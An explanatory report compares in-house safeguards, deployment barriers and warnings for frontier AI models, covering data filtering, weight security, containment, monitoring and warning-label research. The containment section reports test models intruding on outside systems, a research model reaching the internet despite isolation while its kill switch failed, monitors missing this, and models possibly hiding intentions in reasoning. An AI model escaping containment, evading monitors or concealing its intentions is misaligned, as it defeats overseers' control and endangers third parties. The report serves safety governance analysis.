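# Safeguards during development versus warnings at release for AI models that may have dangerous capabilities

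## Restrictions, barriers and warnings across the life of a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or finding and exploiting software flaws that nobody else knows about. The tests are not always conclusive, so a developer may have to decide what to do with a model that looks as if it might have such a capability.

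A company whose model may have dangerous capabilities has roughly three options, which it can combine. It can restrict the model while its own staff are still building and testing it. It can release the model behind technical barriers, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a check on who the customer is. Or it can release the model with a warning and terms of use that forbid the harmful use. Comparing only the first and third options leaves out the technical barriers, which account for a lot of what companies do.

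A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has asked for it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices, counts a capability as dangerous if it could cause significant harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. The same capability can also be useful, as when a model that finds flaws in software helps people repair them.

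Developers set capability thresholds so that they do not have to argue about each model from scratch. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. One example might be the ability to find and exploit serious unknown software flaws in well-defended systems without expert help. The UK government wanted thresholds concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one, but conceded that no fixed set of tests was likely to catch every risk reliably. A developer's published safety policy, also called a frontier safety framework, sets out which safeguards each threshold requires. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as if-then commitments. For example, if a model turns out to be able to help novices make and use a biological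 weapon, the developer tightens its security, deployment controls and monitoring.

### Where harm can start

Models pass through a fairly standard sequence of stages, though Bengio and colleagues note that the stages overlap in practice. Who can use a model and what it can access both change along the way.

In pre-training, developers train a model on an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The file does no harm while it sits on a disk, so the first way it could cause harm is through theft or a leak, which can happen as soon as the weights are worth taking. A model stolen this early also hasn't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. That is why the UK government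 warned that mere possession of some models may be dangerous, even if the developer never deploys them.

Reinforcement learning comes next, as part of post-training. Developers reward the model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones, using human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code works. Recent gains in capability have increasingly come from post-training, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a model that looked unremarkable as a base model may acquire a worrying skill at this stage. Developers also train some models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Chan's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a post from the evaluation group METR, argues that such agents could sabotage research or copy their own weights off the company's hardware, even during training. How likely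 this is depends heavily on the model, but if it did happen during training, tests that a company runs just before release would come too late to catch it.

Internal testing alternates with training. To learn the most a model can do, testers have to deliberately draw out its capabilities, which is called elicitation. The company therefore temporarily runs the model in something like its most dangerous form. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which an agent cannot directly affect the outside world. Testing by outsiders adds further risk. The UK government recommended giving outside testers versions without safety mitigations, since otherwise they would miss what a user could do after getting around those mitigations. It also cautioned that letting testers download a model onto their own hardware raises the chance of a theft or leak.

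Staff often start using a model for their work well before the public hears of it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release; for GPT-4 the period was roughly six months. Some employees may use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of public versions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure among the tasks that can shape a developer's own operations. A mistake or malicious act in this work could carry over into later models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says harm can occur before release through misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous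 systems. It adds that external checks still largely fail to cover this period.

Limited release is the first stage at which customers can misuse the model. The developer gives access to a selected group, commonly through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. If something goes wrong, few people are involved and the developer can cut off their access. For this reason, the UK government advised companies to deploy models in small-scale or reversible ways first.

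General release opens a model to almost anyone, and how much control the developer keeps depends on the form of release. A developer that offers the model through an API keeps the weights and can still change or withdraw the service. If it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it cannot recall the copies, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. Access to new tools or to the internet can make a model more dangerous after release, so the UK government suggested a new risk assessment after such changes.

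### Three kinds of measure

A development-stage safeguard restricts how a model is trained, stored, tested or used inside the company, whether or not the company plans to release it. It applies to the developer's staff, contractors and computer systems. Whether it works on someone who ignores it depends on how the company has built it. Access controls, for example, stop an employee without access rights from copying the weights. By contrast, a rule that staff have only promised to follow offers little more protection than a disclaimer.

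An enforced deployment safeguard is a technical barrier or access rule that takes effect at release and does not need the user's cooperation. Examples are filters on requests and answers, and vetting of customers. Such a safeguard applies to everyone who reaches the model through the developer's service, but users can sometimes get past it. Bengio and colleagues report that people still obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A filter running on the developer's computers also has no effect on a copy of the model running on someone else's.

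A disclaimer is a request that users avoid a harm, made in a warning, usage policy or licence term. It reaches people at the point of use, if they read it. It may bind them legally once they accept the terms, but it does nothing at the time to stop someone who ignores it.

The table shows what each measure could look like for a hypothetical developer whose new model did suspiciously well at finding unknown software flaws in a few tests and poorly in others.

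| | Development-stage safeguard | Enforced deployment safeguard | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Keeps the weights on isolated machines and lets only a few named staff run the model | Admits only vetted security teams and blocks requests for working attack code | Publishes terms that forbid attacks on other people's systems |
| When it acts | During training, testing and internal use | From the first outside use | When a user reads the terms and decides to comply |
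| Whom it binds | Staff, contractors and internal systems | Everyone who uses the developer's service | Users who accept the terms |
| What happens to someone who ignores it | Access fails, if the restriction is technical | The request fails, unless the person finds a way round | Nothing at the moment of use |

The measures in each column target different people. Isolated storage protects against a thief inside the company but not against a paying customer who wants to break into a hospital's network. The customer filter addresses only the second risk, so a developer that is unsure about its model cannot rely on the strictest column alone unless it also decides never to release the model.

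Some measures are hard to classify. Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal takes effect only when someone makes such a request, so it fits better with the barriers. Account closures can also be hard to place. A company may close a customer's account on the grounds that they broke the usage policy, but the loss of access is what stops them.

Other authors classify these measures differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, sorts current practice by level: post-training and the filtering of training data act on the model, monitoring and access control act on its deployment, and evaluations before release inform decisions about both. This is a sensible way to organise engineering work, but it leaves out warnings because the paper covers only technical safeguards. Bengio and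 colleagues include them, listing acceptable use policies directly above access controls in a table of ways to mitigate risk. Both belong in such a table, but a reader could conclude that they work in the same way.

### Why machine safety puts warnings last

Designers of industrial machinery have long had to choose between redesigning a product, fencing off the dangerous part and putting up a warning sign. They settled on that order of preference, which the International Organization for Standardization sets out in a draft revision of ISO 12100, its general standard for safe machine design (ISO, 2025).

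Suppose two moving parts of a machine could crush a hand. The designer should first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, either widening the gap until a hand can pass safely or narrowing it until no hand fits. If that is not practicable, or not enough, the designer adds a safeguard, such as a guard connected to the controls so that the machine will not run while the guard is open. The designer then addresses any remaining risk in the "information for use", which covers instructions, signs, warnings and advice on training.

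This order reflects practical experience. ISO explains that features inherent in a machine tend to keep working, while even a good guard can break or be deliberately defeated, and users may not follow the information. Information comes last because it is the only step that depends entirely on the user acting on it, so ISO does not accept it as a substitute for the earlier steps. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) had already given the same explanation in nearly the same words.

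EU law also requires this order. The Machinery Regulation, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or minimise risks, then protect people against the risks they cannot eliminate, then inform users about any that are left, "in the order given". It applies from 20 January 2027. The 2025 draft of the ISO revision failed its vote, though not over whether warnings should come last. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, one French objection was that a new diagram would let manufacturers bypass the required steps by treating a risk as tolerable. A newer draft is open for comment until mid-September 2026, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body.

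When applied to AI, the three steps do not correspond neatly to the three kinds of measure. Some development-stage safeguards remove a hazard, as when a developer filters virology papers out of the training data so that the model never learns the material. Others, such as securing the weights, guard against a hazard that still exists. The developer of the invented model may not be able to remove the hazard at all. Bengio and colleagues find that data filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and the skill of finding flaws presumably draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model good at programming. Unless the developer chose not to build the model, it would have to rely mostly on guards.

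A larger difference is that some users of an AI model intend harm. ISO leaves illegal misuse of a machine outside the risk assessment, although designers must still consider cyber threats that could affect safety. The operator of a press wants to avoid injury and so has reason to heed a warning sign, but terms of use that forbid cyberattacks must also address people who want to carry one out. If information belongs last even for careful machine operators, the case for putting it last is stronger for deliberate misuse of a model. Accidents with a model are closer to the machine setting, because a programmer who is about to install a faulty repair that the model suggested has every reason to heed a warning.

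ISO asks designers to look for hazards from a machine's transport and installation through its use to its scrapping. This list leaves out the building of the machine, but a model can already be dangerous while it is being developed. Chan's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* draws comparisons with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the people doing the work must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result.

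## How a model is restricted while it is being built

Of the restrictions that developers regularly use while building a model, only filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring a dangerous capability. Securing the weights, isolating the model, reviewing it and pausing work on it leave the capability in place and limit who or what can use it. Filtering may be the obvious place to start for some subjects, but developers have to decide on it earlier than the other restrictions, before they have a model to test.

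### Filtering the training data

A language model learns about viruses from writing about them in its training text. Before pre-training, a developer can filter that text by removing the documents that would teach the dangerous subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes two common filtering tools: keyword lists and classifiers, which are programs (often small models themselves) that sort text into categories.

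Developers can instead deal with a capability after the model has learned it. They can train the model to refuse, or attempt "unlearning", which is further training meant to overwrite specific knowledge. Neither method holds up well against someone who has the model's weights and can train it further (fine-tuning). The Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo refusal training, and that small datasets may bring back "unlearned" knowledge. This is probably because late training mostly suppresses a capability rather than erasing it.

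*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned dangerous material would be harder to corrupt. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The models are small by frontier standards, and the team did not try to match the best models of that size.

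Their full filter has two stages. The team first used a larger language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, in this case biology relevant to weapons. A program then searched every training document for those terms and passed any with fewer than two, which made up 91.58% of the pre-training documents. In the second stage, a classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts checked whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted subject or was ordinary biology. Because the classifier only had to process a small share of the text, it used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

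For the main pre-training data, though, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword list had caught, 8.42% of the documents. They used the classifier in only one version of the data for a shorter final phase of training on higher-quality text, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. The keyword filter must therefore have removed a good deal of harmless biology from the main data. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities, but a vaccine researcher would care more about the model's abilities in biology.

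The team measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps.

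This is a strong result, but it does not show that filtering puts the knowledge permanently out of reach. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models read in training, so a well-funded attacker could presumably train on more. Filtering makes the attack more expensive and requires the attacker to collect the missing text and know how to train a model on it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied at run time, for example through a search tool. A model that has learned no virology can still answer questions about a virology paper it is given. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some protection here. But no defence that the team tried, alone or combined with filtering, held up against an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.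 Filtering is therefore most useful against people who could not have found the right documents themselves. It is less useful when the model is an agent with a web browser, unless the developer also controls what the browser can fetch.

More recent work suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced the unwanted capability as much as removing whole documents did, but harmed other capabilities less because the rest of each document could be kept. The effect grew with scale across a roughly hundredfold range of models. At the largest scale, matching an unfiltered model in medicine would have taken about 7,000 times as much computation with filtered data.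 Filtering also remained effective when some labels were wrong, given enough pre-training. This partly addresses the difficulties of filtering large datasets listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: filtering errors, high costs and damage to data quality.

The trend is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at reconstructing what the filter removed. But the largest of these models had only 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), and frontier models are far larger. That study starts from the premise that nobody yet knows whether the findings from language models carry over to models trained on biological sequences, where filtering is already the preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group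 of organisms that includes humans, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The study trains protein models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering and measures how much computation it takes to restore the missing capability.

For some capabilities, it is hard to know what to remove. The Frontier Model Forum points out that defending computer systems requires some of the same knowledge as attacking them, and that removing all of it would make a model much less useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists this as an open question, with offensive hacking and defensive security as its example. It also lists the question of whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly passed as harmless. The Forum thinks they can, and gives the hypothetical example of a model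 that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis.

Filtering is of limited use as a response to uncertain test results, because a developer has to choose which subjects to remove before pre-training, when the new model has no test results. If the finished model then does suspiciously well on a few tests, the developer can filter only by paying to pre-train again. It can use filtering to prepare for its next model, but it needs another safeguard for the current one. The Forum says that developers currently rely more heavily on safeguards they add at deployment.

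### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters and account checks that the developer adds at release. Unlike data filtering, weight security can be strengthened at any point, including the day after a worrying test result, and it does not make the model less useful.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard in 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, many of them ordinary practice at organisations that take security seriously. Two people have to approve access to the model's weights, so one bribed or careless employee cannot grant it alone. Work computers run only software on an approved list. Other controls try to detect intruders who are already inside and moving between systems.

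One control takes advantage of the enormous size of a frontier model's weights. Most data thefts are easier because the secrets are small; a customer list, for example, may fit in an email attachment. But someone stealing a model needs more or less all of its weights. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. An unusually large outward flow sets off an alarm, and security systems can block it before the copy is complete.

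Suppose, as an invented example, that the weights take up two terabytes. An attacker could copy all of them over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour, perhaps before anyone had looked at the alert. If the connection were limited to ten megabits per second, the same copy would take more than eighteen days, and the attacker would have to go unnoticed throughout. Anthropic hopes eventually to set limits low enough that theft before detection would be very difficult even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

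This advantage is smaller for smaller models. Stored at two bytes per parameter, one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance* would take up about 14 gigabytes, which could leave through the same slow connection in roughly three hours. The limit must also allow legitimate traffic, so the developer needs to know what data normally leaves and why. Anthropic says that working this out improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

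Anthropic called these limits preliminary and aimed its controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It also named more sophisticated insider threats as an area for further work. A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, which is one reason to combine it with rules about who can access the weights. None of these measures protects against a model that causes harm from the computers where it is supposed to be running.

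### Containing a model during training and tests

Developers often test models with the release safeguards switched off, so that the safeguards do not hide what the model can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, notes that models in development may also not have completed their safety training. During this period, the developer relies on the computing environment to prevent harm that refusals and filters might otherwise stop.

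In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic intruded on the systems of outside companies. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and that Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, said running with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the incidents, though he did not point to a specific case.

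The need to measure capability explains only part of this gap. Refusals and output filters can lower a model's score, so testers have reason to remove them. A monitor that watches the model and raises an alarm need not affect the score, so it could stay on during the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. According to Gioino, OpenAI's own report also showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing during the company's incident.

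OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let workloads resume one by one under stricter isolation. The new design assumes that some barrier will eventually fail, so a breach of one workload should not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. The company also began cutting back standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when its owner doesn't need them.

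The August rules extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models above a certain capability. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

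A model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before an answer, does not always reflect what drives its behaviour, according to research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. Investigators also look at what a model does with its tools, so they do not rely entirely on what it writes.

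The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access despite its isolation, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The means of stopping the model apparently failed too, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which includes the words "its kill switch failed".

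OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which describes rules the company published on 18 November. If a research model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work before anyone checks whether the alarm is real. OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to break out of its isolated environments so that engineers can repair the weak points. The October post describes several weak points found this way, including new paths to the internet. OpenAI has not claimed that these environments are impossible to breach.

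Working offline presumably limits what models can practise. A model that will later do research on the web has to learn on stored or simulated pages, which the developer has to build and keep realistic.

OpenAI also built a new central system for stopping its models, described in *Control Room*. The system connects to every research workload in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself goes down, the output stops too. The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule decides to act, so a fast halt does not help if the monitors miss the behaviour.

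### Reviewing a model before staff use it

Containment loosens once a model leaves the research environment, because employees want to use it for their work. At OpenAI, they can then run it with access to the internet and company systems. Giving employees a model is therefore a major safety decision, even if the company has no planned public release date.

OpenAI began to formalise these decisions during the September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk of going ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI treats that level of rigour as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings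 behaviour that is hard to predict.

The wording of the September guidelines covers any frontier run. By contrast, OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the threshold it calls Critical, although it then requires them "irrespective of deployment plans". If the September guidelines are applied as written, nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before asking for the safety argument, so the guidelines are unusually well suited to a model whose test results are unclear.

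*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), a Chinese article by 卜 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team writes the safety case, which has to cover how the team is training the model to behave, containing it and monitoring it. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

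The guidelines continue to apply after approval. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run. Leaders answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. According to 卜, OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

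By November, the company was describing a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

| Decision | What OpenAI examines beforehand | What the model can reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue frontier reinforcement learning | The safety case and the dissenting report | Isolated computers without live internet access |
| Let employees use the model | Whether it behaves as intended, and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | The internet and company systems |
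| Release it to outside users | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, and outside tests of the most capable models and their protections against misuse | Customers and whatever they connect it to |

The check on the monitors is a useful addition to the middle row. A model may behave well in every test and still do something harmful in its third week of office work, so the company needs some evidence that its monitors would detect the harm. Providing this evidence is less demanding than proving the model harmless, and it gives reviewers something concrete to examine when the evidence about capability is mixed.

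OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports on limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff ran into new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Persistence makes such a model useful, but it also gives the model more opportunities to do something unwanted than a short test can cover. Giving the model to a few employees first limited the number of people and systems involved, though those employees were still exposed to problems that testing had not revealed.

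The reviewers also depend on the rest of the system. A veto stops a training run only if nobody can start one without approval, and an argument about containment is only as reliable as the latest attempt to break out. The people who hold the veto also have a conflict of interest, since they work for the company that wants to train the model. The dissenting report helps because an employee with doubts is assigned to object and does not have to volunteer.

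### Slowing or stopping a training run

The simplest of these restrictions is to pause the run. During a pause, the model gains no new capabilities from the run and takes no actions within it. Meanwhile, the developer can repair a barrier, extend the monitoring or run more tests. OpenAI did this between 20 September and 1 October, while it investigated and closed the gap in its defences.

A developer can also pause one run and continue others. In August, amid concern about the cyber capabilities of its model Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it trained and tested at smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Small runs are cheaper and presumably less dangerous, so it is sensible to look for problems there. But they can't reveal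 a capability that only appears at the larger scale, which may be the one that worried the developer.

A developer can also finish training a model and then delay the next step. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has done this with GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that did not yet meet its safety standards. The company accepts that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases, but says this gives it more confidence to proceed.

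Stopping work on a model doesn't remove what it has already learned. The weights remain on the company's computers, where a thief could still take them, so the company has to keep protecting them during the pause. Employees can also keep using an earlier version unless the company withdraws it. If the pause covers tests, it interrupts research that might show whether the model is safe. OpenAI had this problem in August, when many workloads had to wait for more secure environments, and it gave priority to its safety and alignment work.

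The harder problem is deciding when to resume work after a pause. After a security failure there is something definite to repair, as there was in September. An unclear test result provides no clear end point, because another month of testing may leave the developer just as unsure. A pause is more useful if the developer says at the outset what evidence would let work resume and what it will do if it never gets that evidence.

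## What warnings and terms of use can and cannot prevent

Isolated computers, vetoes and pauses restrict people and machines that the developer controls. Outside users are harder to restrict, and the easiest way to influence them is to tell them what might go wrong and what they must not do. Disclaimers are also attractive because a company can warn about a possible danger without first settling whether the test results prove it.

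### Where developers put their warnings

Some warnings appear inside the product during use. A chatbot that interprets someone's blood test may add that it is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched chatbots' answers for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". People presumably read this kind of warning more often than any other, since it comes with the answer they wanted.

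Companies also caution people when they launch a product. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. In a post quoted by PC Gamer (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "cutting edge and experimental" and advised against high-stakes uses. Someone who started using it three months later may never have seen that post.

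A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a service. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's Usage Policies apply to everyone who uses ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI also prohibits users from bypassing its safety measures. The company can close an account for a breach, so a usage policy has more force than a warning, but only after someone notices the breach.

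System cards contain warnings for a more technical audience. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with two open-weight models, OpenAI acknowledged that "malicious parties could potentially enhance the model's harmful capabilities". Researchers, officials and business customers can use such a statement when they judge the product, but few casual chatbot users will have read a system card.

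Licence terms set the conditions under which people may copy, change and use a model. They matter most for open-weight models, because people can run those without opening an account with the developer.

### From reading to acting

A warning or term of use can prevent harm only if someone who is able to avert the harm sees it, understands it, believes it and complies with it. Suppose a company warns users not to connect an AI agent to their work email. Four-fifths of them see the notice, nine-tenths of those understand it, four-fifths of those believe it, and half of those comply. At least half of the remaining users pass each step, but only about 29% of all users keep the agent out of their email.

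Researchers have studied this sequence for decades using labels on cigarettes, chemicals and other products. The largest of three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments and surveys, covers 243 effect sizes from 66 papers, with 33,243 participants. It appeared in Purmehdi's doctoral thesis, *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016), and in a journal as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017).

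Purmehdi also summarises the two earlier analyses. Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, pooled 15 studies and found that product warnings promoted safe behaviour overall, but much of the variation between studies remained unexplained. Argo and Main (2004) collected 72 effect sizes and looked separately at attention, comprehension, recall, judgement and behaviour. Purmehdi kept those five stages and also distinguished labels about using a product safely from labels about using less of it or stopping.

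The effect sizes in the table are correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would mean a perfect relationship. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Stage | Labels about cutting down or stopping | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 (0.20 to 0.44) | 0.35 (0.25 to 0.46) |
| Comprehension | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.55) | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.42) |
| Recall | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.44) | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.41) |
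| Judgement | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.30) | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.33) |
| Behaviour | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.27) | 0.39 (0.31 to 0.47) |

Suppose half the participants in an experiment see a label, and half of all participants behave safely. A correlation of 0.18 would then mean that 59% of those who saw the label behaved safely, against 41% of the others. A correlation of 0.39 would mean about 70% against 30%. The real figures are harder to interpret because they mix comparisons between a label and no label with comparisons between better and worse labels. Purmehdi found a correlation of 0.24 for the presence of a label alone, across all stages.

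The two kinds of label differ mainly in how well they get people to act. Purmehdi attributes this to people weighing the burden of complying. Someone who puts on gloves can still use the cleaning fluid, but a smoker who complies has to give up the cigarette. A notice telling programmers to check a model's code before running it resembles the label about gloves. A term forbidding cyberattacks would require an attacker to give up the whole project, so the column with the weaker results is the better guide to its effect. Even those results probably overstate how well the term would work, because many smokers, unlike attackers, already want to stop.

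These averages also don't reliably predict how well any single label will work. For behaviour, an individual study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.30, meaning the label backfires, to 0.88. Laboratory experiments supplied 153 of the 243 effect sizes, and Purmehdi warns that such experiments tend to inflate effects. Few studies of warnings have counted injuries.

The design of a warning affects how well it works. A more noticeable position on the product had a correlation of 0.32 with effectiveness. The correlation was 0.23 for frightening pictures, but only 0.03 for pictures that merely caught the eye. *The Effect of Graphic Warnings on Sugary-Drink Purchasing* reports a field test in a cafeteria, where graphic labels reduced sugary drinks from 21.4% of drinks bought to 18.2%, mostly because people bought water instead. That reduction could be worthwhile for public health,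 where every drink avoided helps a little, but it would be a poor result for a hazard where one failure could be catastrophic.

How easy a warning is to follow can matter more than its wording. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017), a text on safety recalls, describes an experiment with a sign on a broken door that could injure people. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was only several feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball likewise increased the use of goggles only when goggles were available right beside the courts. For an AI product, the equivalent would be a button next to the warning about email that disconnects the agent from email.

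The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports that Altman had decided not to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to his computer, but changed his mind after two hours because the agent seemed to behave reasonably. He almost certainly saw, understood and believed the warning. He explained that the tools are very convenient and rarely fail, so people stop worrying about failures that could be catastrophic.

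It is generally hard to warn people effectively about rare disasters. *Don't look here*, an article from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, argues that risk warnings work best for harms that are both severe and likely, especially if people do not already know about them. Using warnings indiscriminately may backfire. Warnings can also increase trust. According to ISRAEL21c, Yael Steinhart of Tel Aviv University and two colleagues found that a warning could reduce consumption at first but later make people view the product more favourably, because it made the manufacturer seem trustworthy. An AI company that publishes frank warnings could gain trust in the same way without making the model any safer.

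### Warnings that disappear

Chatbots sometimes answer without a warning. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues asked models from several companies, dating from 2022 to 2025, 500 common medical questions three times each. They counted as warnings only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. Advice to see a doctor did not count.

The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from only one model. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer could also be dangerous.

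Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is inconsistent with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, so an average across the four 2025 models should be around 10%. The reported decline for text questions does not have this inconsistency.

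The team accessed the models through their APIs, so the results would not include a fixed notice shown in a company's own app. They also did not test whether the disclaimers influenced anyone. But their findings show that a company cannot rely on a warning that the model has to generate each time. A later model may drop the warning, and outsiders may not be able to tell why, because developers do not publish details of the training that shapes these messages.

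The image models that diagnosed more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Warning less as accuracy improves makes some sense if mistakes are the only concern, although Sharma and colleagues worry that users will trust the answers too much. For dangerous capabilities, greater accuracy is instead a reason for more caution, because a more accurate answer to someone planning an attack makes harm more likely.

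### When the reader cannot or will not prevent the harm

Someone who wants to make a weapon may read, understand and believe a warning about weapons and still carry on. The warning might even encourage them, because it suggests that the model could help.

A high rate of compliance with a usage policy gives little assurance that the policy will prevent attacks. Suppose a service has ten million users, ten of whom want to use it for an attack. The policy could persuade 99.99% of users to behave responsibly and still fail to persuade any of those ten.

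Warnings and terms of use can also fail when the person harmed is not the user. A hospital's patients don't see the terms that an attacker accepted before breaking into its network, and they could not enforce them if they did. Careless users can harm others too. If an employee connects an agent to a customer database against the company's advice, the employee saves an hour and the customers lose their privacy. The warning goes to the employee, who would have to do the extra work of following it but would get little of the benefit.

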